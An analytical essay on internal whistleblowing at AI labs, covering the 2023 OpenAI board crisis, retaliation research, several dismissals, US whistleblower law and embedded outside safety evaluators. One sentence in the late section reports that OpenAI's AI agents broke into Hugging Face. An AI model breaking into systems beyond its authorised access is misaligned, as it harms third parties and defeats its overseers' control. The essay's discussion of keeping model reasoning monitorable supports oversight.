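Murati apparently raised her complaints about Altman with him first, in a document dated 30 September 2022 that Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear about them from others. By the autumn of 2023 she was passing screenshots to Sutskever. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", although the screenshots included the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review.

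Sutskever took longer to report. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, shows that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left for unrelated reasons. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he said at the trial he had spent about a year gathering evidence.

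OpenAI's charter and the board's legal powers did not change in 2023. But if an employee had written to the board in January, at least one director would not have expected it to act, while in October a majority would have been willing to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees could see who the directors were but had no good way to tell which of them were Altman's friends.

The board's membership was also in dispute. Toner testified that Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said this did not meet the directors' agreed standard for a conflict. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer.

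In October Toner published a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, and by her account Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. Sutskever agreed at one point that she should go, and testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. So Sutskever had doubts about her as a director within a few weeks of reporting Altman to her, or perhaps while he was doing so.

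### The memo

Toner said that two executives described their experiences with Altman to the directors in a series of conversations, mostly in October 2023, after not having felt comfortable doing so before. They said they could not trust him and saw no point in giving him more feedback, and they used the phrase "psychological abuse". Toner said they had since tried to minimise what they had told the board. She did not name them in the interview, but in 2026 she testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had strengthened the board's own.

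D'Angelo, or possibly all three outside directors, then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo that began by alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he worried it might leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them [the discussions] disappear". Toner gave a similar reason for the board's secrecy, and both were acting on James's worry about warning the accused.

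OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever how he had checked the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Altman had allegedly misreported what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo also claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to these people, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

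Sutskever does not deserve all the blame for this, because an employee who reports a concern does not usually have to prove it first, and his memo suggested people the directors might want to interview. He testified that he did not know whether they did. The question about GPT-4 Turbo was unusually easy to check, since one conversation with Kwon might have settled what the legal department had said. But the directors thought Altman would hear of it if they asked around, so they kept the report secret, which protected it from interference but also made it hard to investigate.

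### From the dismissal to the return

The decision lasted less than a week.

- **16 November:** Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.
- **17 November:** The board announced the decision and removed Brockman as a director. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.
- **18 or 19 November:** The directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks were extremely brief.
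- **19 November:** The board said that it stood by its decision. That night it chose Emmett Shear, an outsider, to replace Murati.
- **20 November:** Employees threatened in a letter to resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. More than 750 signed it within days, Murati first and Sutskever among them.
- **21 November:** The board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

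Neither the employees nor Microsoft could vote to reinstate Altman. But the employees could leave, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. If they had accepted, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

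Toner sees Murati's role differently. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati was important to making the decision legitimate but seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

Confidentiality helped the board get the report about Altman, but it also made the decision to fire him harder to defend. The board had told staff very little, and one of the few people who could have told them more did not want to. Most of the employees who signed the letter calling for his return presumably did not know that its first signatory had supplied much of the evidence against him. The directors could hardly have told them without exposing someone who had confided in them.

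### Support or fear?

In 2024, Toner explained the pressure to bring Altman back. She said employees had heard that the only alternative was the destruction of the company, and some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares. They were also afraid, she said, because people had seen Altman retaliate against critics, so those with bad experiences of him did not dare to object to his return. She also said that Altman had already had similar trouble at two earlier companies, so the personalities on OpenAI's board could not explain the trouble there.

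Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded in a statement that more than 95 per cent of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's return. He did not address Toner's specific claims. The figure shows that very few people refused to sign, but not how many signed because they admired Altman and how many because they feared him or feared for their jobs. Toner was describing what employees had told her or what she inferred, and few of them have described this fear under oath.

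Money may have mattered less to Sutskever than to others. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his shares, which Heath reports were worth about $4 billion at the time. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If the chief scientist misjudged his colleagues this badly, outside directors who visited mainly for board meetings had little chance of predicting how employees would react.

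### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and its public statement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. But the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

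That last phrase means that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman, not that they were wrong to do so. The finding about discretion implies that they were entitled to dismiss him. The special committee's statement of full confidence in Altman was a separate judgement.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is compatible with McCauley's account, in which four of the six incidents involved safety reviews or safety expertise, if the directors worried more about whether they could believe what Altman told them about GPT-4's reviews than about whether GPT-4 was dangerous. Similarly, if an employee reports that an executive misstated a safety approval, the company can later describe the matter as a loss of trust that had nothing to do with safety.

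Witnesses disagreed about whether the committee was independent. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had previously proposed him as a director. She recalled Taylor mentioning that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, testified that her main concern was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Her connection to Musk is a reason for caution, but her concern is reasonable. The summary does not say whether Altman misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo, and there is still no public answer, although this was the one allegation that somebody could have checked in an afternoon.

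Along with the findings, the board announced three new directors and Altman's return as a director. It adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created more committees, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gave junior staff a way to report concerns without knowing a director. But it would not have prevented the crisis, because the complaints in 2023 did reach the directors.

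### Did the channel work?

On the most favourable reading, reporting to the board worked. Two executives told the directors that they could not trust the chief executive, and within weeks the directors used their greatest power and fired him. Few boards respond to a complaint so strongly. On this reading, a board is worth telling, especially if the employee has documents.

But the people complaining were a chief technology officer and a director whose vote the board needed, and an engineer would not have had the same influence. The board's action didn't fix the problem either. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that her difficulties with Altman continued after he returned. TU Delft's version of De George's rule depends on whether the superior will do anything effective, so by that measure the channel failed even though the board acted.

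A second reading is that the board was too weak, because employees, investors and Microsoft could reverse what it did. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". If this is right, an employee would need to consider who could reverse the board's decision as well as who sits on the board. If the complaint is about a popular chief executive, almost everyone the company depends on may have that power.

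This reading is much less convincing for smaller requests. The engineer wants someone to run the missing test, and hundreds of employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over that. Removing a CEO is one of the hardest things a board can try to do, so the crisis is weak evidence that directors cannot order an inquiry, delay a release or make an executive correct a false statement.

Others blame the board's conduct. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and put this down to the directors' inexperience. WilmerHale's findings about the missing inquiry and the lack of a hearing support him, as does Murati's testimony that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". The directors argue that a slower process would have given Altman time to stop them. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy before 17 November, but a poor one for saying so little afterwards, when Altman already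 knew and the staff were deciding whom to believe.

If poor process was the cause, a better-run board could have succeeded with the same complaint. The person reporting can help by separating what she saw from what others told her and naming people who could confirm it. She can also tell the directors in advance which parts they may repeat to staff and whether they may use her name. Murati's and Sutskever's material was weakest on these points.

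The last reading is that employees legitimately checked a bad decision. They knew the company better than the outside directors did, and they would suffer much of the harm if it collapsed. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. That view may be defensible, because a nonprofit's duty is to its mission and not to the survival of a business. But employees could reasonably object to directors who took that risk and would not explain why.

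However, the letter is very weak evidence about whether the complaint was justified, because its signatories had not read the memo and could not judge whether Altman had misled the board. They were also under pressure, and some had a large financial interest in the outcome. An employee who accepts this reading should expect her colleagues to matter as much as her directors if her complaint threatens the company. A confidential report to a regulator does not depend on colleagues' support in the same way.

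The evidence best fits a mixture of the second and third readings. By staying silent, the directors lost the support of people they might have persuaded, and once those people had somewhere else to go, the board's legal powers could not keep the company together. Nobody can say whether a fuller explanation on 17 November would have changed the result, though Toner's critics tend to assume it would have. Even with that explanation, the shares and the jobs would have been at risk.

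### Confidence in the board afterwards

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She stayed for another year and left after the company told her it was dissolving her team.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in the spring of 2024 and signed the Right to Warn letter soon afterwards. He has said he quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. His stated reason does not single out the board crisis, so it is better evidence that he had lost confidence than of why. Campbell and Kokotajlo were also among the staff most likely to care about a board's interest in safety. Many of their colleagues probably had more confidence in the company once Altman was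 back.

Toner and McCauley acted on a complaint about a chief executive and were off the board within days. The next director who receives such a complaint will know this, and might reasonably choose a quieter remedy or do nothing. But there is little evidence that OpenAI punished the two people who complained. Murati kept her job after Altman's return and left later. Sutskever lost his board seat and resigned in 2024, but he testified that he left because he had a new vision better suited to a new company.

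### Other boards

Some of what went wrong was particular to OpenAI in 2023. The board had only six members, three of them insiders, and had been deadlocked over whom to add. OpenAI's present board is larger and has a safety committee, and a separate trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors. A more experienced board would probably hire outside investigators before acting and prepare an explanation for the staff.

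Any lab whose researchers could move together to a wealthy partner faces the threat that they will leave, however the lab appoints its directors. Microsoft was well placed to hire OpenAI's staff because it already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. An employee who wants to accuse a chief executive therefore has reason to look at the company's partners and investors as well as its charter.

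One famous failure is also weak evidence about how often boards succeed. If directors quietly made a chief executive correct a false statement about a safety review, the public would probably never hear of it. The public mostly learns of cases in which the board and the chief executive fought openly. A board that received a complaint about a missed test and had someone run the test would be a more useful comparison for the engineer, but the labs publish no figures on such cases.

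## What happens to employees who report internally?

There is little evidence that OpenAI punished Murati or Sutskever, but few employees have as much power as they did. When the engineer told her manager about the skipped test, she gave him a chance to hide evidence, as James warned, and identified herself to someone who sets her pay and writes her performance review. Until a regulator learns that there is something to investigate, the people she has accused, and others who depend on them, control her career and most of the evidence. De George's third condition makes this period longer because she must first take her report up to the board, and at each step someone more powerful learns about her while nobody outside the company knows.

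### Punishment, exclusion and pretext

Retaliation is easiest to recognise when it is open, such as a written warning that mentions the employee's report. It can also be a series of smaller changes. Her manager might stop inviting her to the meetings where the team decides on releases, move her to another project, or withdraw her access to unreleased models. None of these changes needs a formal decision, and each could have an innocent explanation. Losing access matters more at an AI lab than at most companies, because a researcher who cannot run the newest model cannot do much of her job or gather further evidence.

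A company may also dismiss someone for reporting a problem and give another reason, such as poor performance, a leak or a reorganisation. Outsiders have great trouble telling such a pretext from a genuine reason. People who report problems sometimes do perform badly or break rules, and a company shouldn't have to keep them just because they reported something.

### How common is retaliation?

Almost half of employees who report misconduct say that they suffered for it. The Global Business Ethics Survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2023), a US nonprofit, found a global median of 46 per cent across 26 kinds of misconduct. The survey measures what employees perceive, so it may include people who wrongly blame their report for a missed promotion and leave out people who never learn that a manager blocked their pay rise because they reported.

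It is hard to say whether retaliation is becoming more common. The initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the US rate at 44 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in 2013, but the initiative has since changed its questions and has no global trend data from before 2020. Other surveys give quite different rates. In one by the accounting firm EY, only 16 per cent of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting misconduct. EY may have included employees who had never seen anyone report anything, which would explain much of the gap.

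Outcomes look much worse in studies of known whistleblowers. India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* is an interview with a researcher whose team studied 394 of them. Of those who had reported internally, 69 per cent had lost their jobs through dismissal, forced resignation or forced retirement. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined every reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and found that employees revealed 19 per cent of them. According to Fulcrum Inquiry's (2007) summary of the study, 82 per cent of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower included an allegation that the employee had been fired, had quit under duress or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

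These figures differ so much partly because they come from different samples. Suppose the engineer's manager thanks her and runs the test. She might mention this in a workplace survey, but newspapers won't write about her and researchers won't recruit her as a whistleblower. The fraud study includes only frauds that became public, so it leaves out every case where an internal report led the company to stop in time. It therefore greatly overstates the risk of an ordinary internal report, although it may be a fair guide to what happens when an employee exposes something that could ruin her bosses.

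Surveys have the opposite problem, because they can measure retaliation only among people who took the risk of reporting. In *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell found from Gallup polling data that 60 per cent of employees who knew of unethical behaviour did not report it. Employees were more likely to report it when they trusted their leaders. Those who reported may therefore have worked in safer places than those who stayed silent, and some of the silent employees might have fared worse than the 46 per cent suggests if they had reported.

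The engineer can't work out her own odds of retaliation from either kind of study, and nobody has published a retaliation rate for AI labs. But her workplace probably predicts retaliation better than her personality does. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and concluded that features of the situation might best predict retaliation. They also found that the factors associated with an intention to report differed from those associated with actually reporting. A lab therefore learns rather little about what its staff will do by asking whether they would feel free to raise a concern.

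### Is it safer to go outside?

The older studies suggest that the engineer would not protect herself by going straight to an outside body. Dworkin and Baucus (1998), in *Internal vs. external whistleblowers*, analysed 33 cases of people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. The external whistleblowers had suffered more extensive retaliation than the internal ones, although they had better evidence and tended to be more effective at changing the organisation. In the study of 394 whistleblowers, 84 per cent of those who had reported externally lost their jobs, 15 percentage points more than those who had reported internally.

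Everyone in Dworkin and Baucus's sample had lost a job, so their study doesn't measure how likely dismissal is. Both comparisons depend on the researchers, and usually the employer, knowing who had gone outside. An employee who writes to a regulator in confidence without her employer finding out is unlikely to appear in either sample. External whistleblowers may also have reported internally first and gone outside after the retaliation began. The evidence suggests that an employee who fears for her job should be wary of a newspaper interview, but it gives her little reason to avoid a confidential report to a regulator.

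### Two dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 after he had worked there for about a year. He then published a widely read essay on the future of AI and used it as the investment thesis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

A former OpenAI employee says he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he then received a formal warning from HR. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. He had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence, and asked for their feedback. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies.

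In remarks quoted by NDTV, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's leaders were "very unhappy" that he had shared the memo with the board, and that the directors had apparently "hassled" them about security. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it explicitly told him the memo was a major reason. He also said a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

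If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he used the most senior internal channel available, the directors took his report seriously, and their response made things worse for him. But he gave this account on a podcast, not under oath, and has an obvious interest in how people understand his dismissal. A company can also have a good reason to discipline someone for sending a sensitive document outside. Outsiders cannot judge whether his document was sensitive without reading it, and they have similar difficulty judging the cases of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 after a dispute about contact with an outside evaluator.

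Even less is public about the firing of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. She had criticised a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by The Currency. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

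Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes that the *Journal* relied partly on anonymous sources. It is suspicious that the executive was fired after objecting to a product feature, but someone in charge of product policy presumably objects to many plans, so almost any dismissal would follow some objection. It is also unclear whether she made a formal report or simply argued against the feature as part of her job. If a colleague did complain about her, he was using an internal channel too, and her criticism of a product would not have been a fair reason for OpenAI to ignore him. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

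### Chatterjee and Google

Satrajit Chatterjee's dispute with Google is much better documented because he sued. It concerned scientific claims and possible fraud, not model safety, but it shows in unusual detail how a conflict over an internal report can develop. Chatterjee (2023) gives his side under penalty of perjury in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, though no court has tested most of his account.

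Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating a Google method that used AI to lay out computer chips. In April 2020 Google researchers, including the head of research, Jeff Dean, announced that the method could produce "superhuman" layouts. Chatterjee's team ran its own experiments that summer and found mixed results. He came to believe that Google was misleading its shareholders and a company with which it was discussing a $120 million cloud deal. He gave the team's findings to Dean and others.

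In April 2021 Google issued Chatterjee a written warning for, among other things, "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and his pay, and barred him from promotion that year. In June *Nature* published a paper on the method. Chatterjee emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and two senior managers, and asked that Dean step back from the matter because of a conflict of interest. According to Chatterjee, one of those managers, Jay Yagnik, told him not to post his caveats on an internal mailing list and said he would not look into possible misconduct.

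Chatterjee and several colleagues then wrote a paper critical of the method. Yagnik, who reported to Dean, set up a committee to decide whether Google should publish it. The committee's chair also reported up to Dean, and Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent. In March 2022 the committee refused to approve the paper, and Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google fired him shortly afterwards. He also alleges that a co-author lost a promotion for spending too much time on the paper, so people who had not led the complaint may also have faced consequences.

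Android Police reported that Google told the *New York Times* it had fired Chatterjee "with cause". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Faces Internal Battle Over Research on AI to Speed Chip Design*, Anna Goldie, one of the method's lead researchers, said Chatterjee had harassed her and her colleague Azalia Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about their work. His lawyer denied it.

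*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) calls the committee independent and says it found that the critical paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. It also says that *Nature* investigated the published paper and upheld it, and that Google has used the method in several generations of its chips. It quotes a Google investigator's record that Chatterjee, the whistleblower, suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee says that Google misquoted him and that he had extensive evidence.

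*AlphaChip (controversy)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a 2025 study from the University of California, San Diego, that repeated earlier tests with more computing power and found that the method did not consistently beat established ones. This makes Chatterjee's doubts about the results look reasonable, but it does not establish fraud, since researchers can overstate a result without meaning to deceive anyone.

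Chatterjee reported his concerns the way the exhaustion condition requires. He went to his managers, the head of research, HR, the chief executive and a review committee, and he was about to go to the board. If his account is accurate, Google punished him at an early step and fired him when he said he would take the matter to the board. In his account, no regulator was involved.

### Proving the real reason

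An employee who reports fraud at a publicly traded US company does not have to prove that her employer wanted revenge. The Supreme Court settled this in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS, and regulations required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it. The supervisor told him not to alienate them and to write what the business wanted. The supervisor had recently given Murray a very good review but later recommended removing him, and UBS fired him.

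UBS argued that Murray had shown no evidence of hostility on the supervisor's part. The Court held unanimously that he did not need any. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a case like his has two stages:

1. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the decision to punish her. It need not have been the only reason, or the main one.
2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing if she had never made the report.

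UBS warned that employers would have to pay for legitimate personnel decisions. The Court answered that the second stage protects employers, because a company with a good independent reason for its decision can prove it. A manager who had recorded an employee's poor work for months before the employee reported would be in a stronger position than one who discovered it the week after.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same contributing-factor standard. California applies a similar test to claims under section 1102.5 and SB 53, which matter more to most lab employees.

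At the second stage, a court imagines an otherwise identical employee who made no report. For Aschenbrenner, this would be a researcher who sent the same document to the same three people but never wrote to the board. If colleagues had often shared such documents and kept their jobs, the leak would look like a pretext for firing him. For Beiermeister, it would be an executive who faced the same allegation of discrimination but supported the adult feature. In both cases the useful evidence is in the company's files, which an employee can normally see only by suing.

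The comparison with an identical employee who never alleged fraud works less well for Chatterjee, because part of the misconduct Google accused him of was the report itself. Google would have had no reason to warn the other employee for that. The company would do better to argue that he had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach of the law, or that it objected to how he treated colleagues and would have objected whatever he was complaining about. He does not have to show that the *Nature* paper was fraudulent, so the dispute about chip layouts matters less to the case than either side's public statements imply.

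Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that Google also described the whole matter as "a disagreement between scientists". In a tentative ruling in July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung refused to dismiss the case on that ground, because an internal dispute can also be a disclosure of suspected unlawful conduct. The ruling meant only that Chatterjee's allegations, if true, could support a claim. AI labs are likely to make Google's argument too, since many safety concerns begin as technical disagreements.

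A similar defence is that reporting problems was part of the employee's job. In *Han v. Pfizer*, a compliance analyst sued under section 1102.5 after Pfizer dismissed him for what it called poor performance. According to the law firm Proskauer, Pfizer argued that the law did not protect his reports because finding compliance risks was part of his job, and the court rejected that argument. The ruling is useful to safety researchers, because reporting problems is often most of their work.

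Even under a favourable legal test, an employee can prove that she reported wrongdoing and still lose her case. SightsIn Plus reports that a British tribunal accepted that a Google employee was a whistleblower but found no link between her reports and her redundancy. She was one of 26 people in her department who lost their jobs in a wider restructuring, and the judge found Google's explanation credible. Reorganisations are common at fast-growing AI labs, so a manager who wanted to remove someone would usually have an opportunity soon. But most people who lose their jobs in a reorganisation are not victims of retaliation, and a tribunal needs more than suspicious timing to identify those who are.

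Winning can also take many years. UBS fired Murray in 2012, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2024, but in February 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial. Employment Law Worldview quotes the trial judge's instruction that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, and the appeals court held that this wording was too loose. The law can compensate an employee for retaliation, but she should not count on it to keep her in her job or to get a dangerous model withdrawn in the meantime.

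### How much risk excuses an employee?

A reasonable standard would excuse an employee from using an internal channel only if she has specific evidence that using it for this complaint would expose her to serious harm, and if that harm would be out of proportion to what the report could achieve. If an ordinary chance of retaliation were enough, nearly everyone would be excused, given the 46 per cent figure, and the exhaustion condition would mean very little. Requiring near-certain dismissal would be too strict, because an employee can hardly ever be that sure in advance.

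Chatterjee had such evidence after April 2021, when Google put in writing that it was punishing him partly for alleging fraud. It would have been unfair to make him repeat the allegation to more senior people before going to a regulator. The engineer has much less evidence. Her manager's silence is unpleasant, but it isn't a threat. She would have a better case if the last person to question a release had lost access to the models soon afterwards, or if the person who receives reports worked for the executive who cancelled the test.

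An employee's duty to go public also depends on her circumstances, because losing a job is much worse for someone whose visa depends on it than for someone with valuable shares and offers from other labs. Some people will object that the duty shouldn't depend on how rich or secure someone is, but most duties that require a sacrifice do, and De George already lets the size of the sacrifice affect whether an employee must go public.

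This kind of excuse applies only to the dangerous channels. An engineer who is afraid of the executive could still ask the safety researcher to check the logs.

Companies can reply that a frightened employee should use an anonymous hotline or write to the board, which is a good reply where these channels are sound. Cynthia Cooper, who ran an internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, could report to people the chief financial officer did not control. She kept going after he asked her to postpone the audit. Ravishankar's *Encouraging Internal Whistleblowing* recounts that she alerted the board's audit committee, and the company's accounting fraud came to light.

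Employees who report to the board depend on directors to protect their identity. According to Aschenbrenner, when the board pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders knew whose memo had prompted the questions. Directors may also be reluctant to raise concerns themselves. In EY's survey, 43 per cent of board members said they had kept quiet about a concern of their own in the previous two years, compared with 19 per cent of employees.

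Anonymity works badly when few people could have written the report, as with the skipped test. It can also weaken a later legal claim, because an employee who hid her identity has to show that the manager who punished her had guessed it. Section 1102.5 protects someone whose employer merely believes she made a report, but proving what a manager believed is hard. A company can make the reporter harder to identify by checking several recent releases for missing tests instead of only the one in the complaint. The engineer would have little excuse for not using the hotline if her company did this, but she would be right to go elsewhere if it simply forwarded her note to the team that skipped the test.

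## Does talking to an outside safety evaluator count as going outside?

An engineer who has reason to distrust the hotline may be able to talk to a more independent safety evaluator at her own workplace. Since October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, have worked inside Anthropic on company computers. OpenAI has agreed to narrower arrangements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators don't work for the labs, but the labs have chosen to share secrets with them, and some lab employees talk to them as part of their job. De George's rule assumes that an employee can tell who counts as an outsider, but she often can't tell whether these evaluators do.

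Talking to an outside safety evaluator doesn't count as going outside for the purposes of the exhaustion condition if the company has authorised the conversation. It usually doesn't exhaust an internal channel either, because an evaluator cannot make the company do anything.

### What the labs promised

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing for these pilots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still presented outside assessment mainly as extra evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. This outside work had little to do with employees' complaints about how their company behaved.

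After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the labs permanently. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that such evaluators would be able to speak directly to employees, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. It added that nobody had yet set standards for how they should report what they find. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors that month. They include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety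 assessors should test* (2026). An employee who tells an assessor something urgent therefore shouldn't expect the public to hear about it soon.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

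### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, news broke that the company had fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) summarised the first reports, which said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, some of it about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers.

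The three were in quite different positions, by their own accounts.

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** also worked on that investigation. In addition, he was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he did this in coordination with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI told him, he says, that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.
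- **Wang** helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

Even by her own account, Wang's dismissal was not based on anything she told an evaluator. But she thinks the stated reasons don't make sense, and that her former colleagues will conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

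On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and posted it online. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its internal policies for it as it went along. They denied leaking a story to *The Information* about less monitorable models, which they said had damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

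They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations. The last request included clear rules on how employees may work with those organisations.

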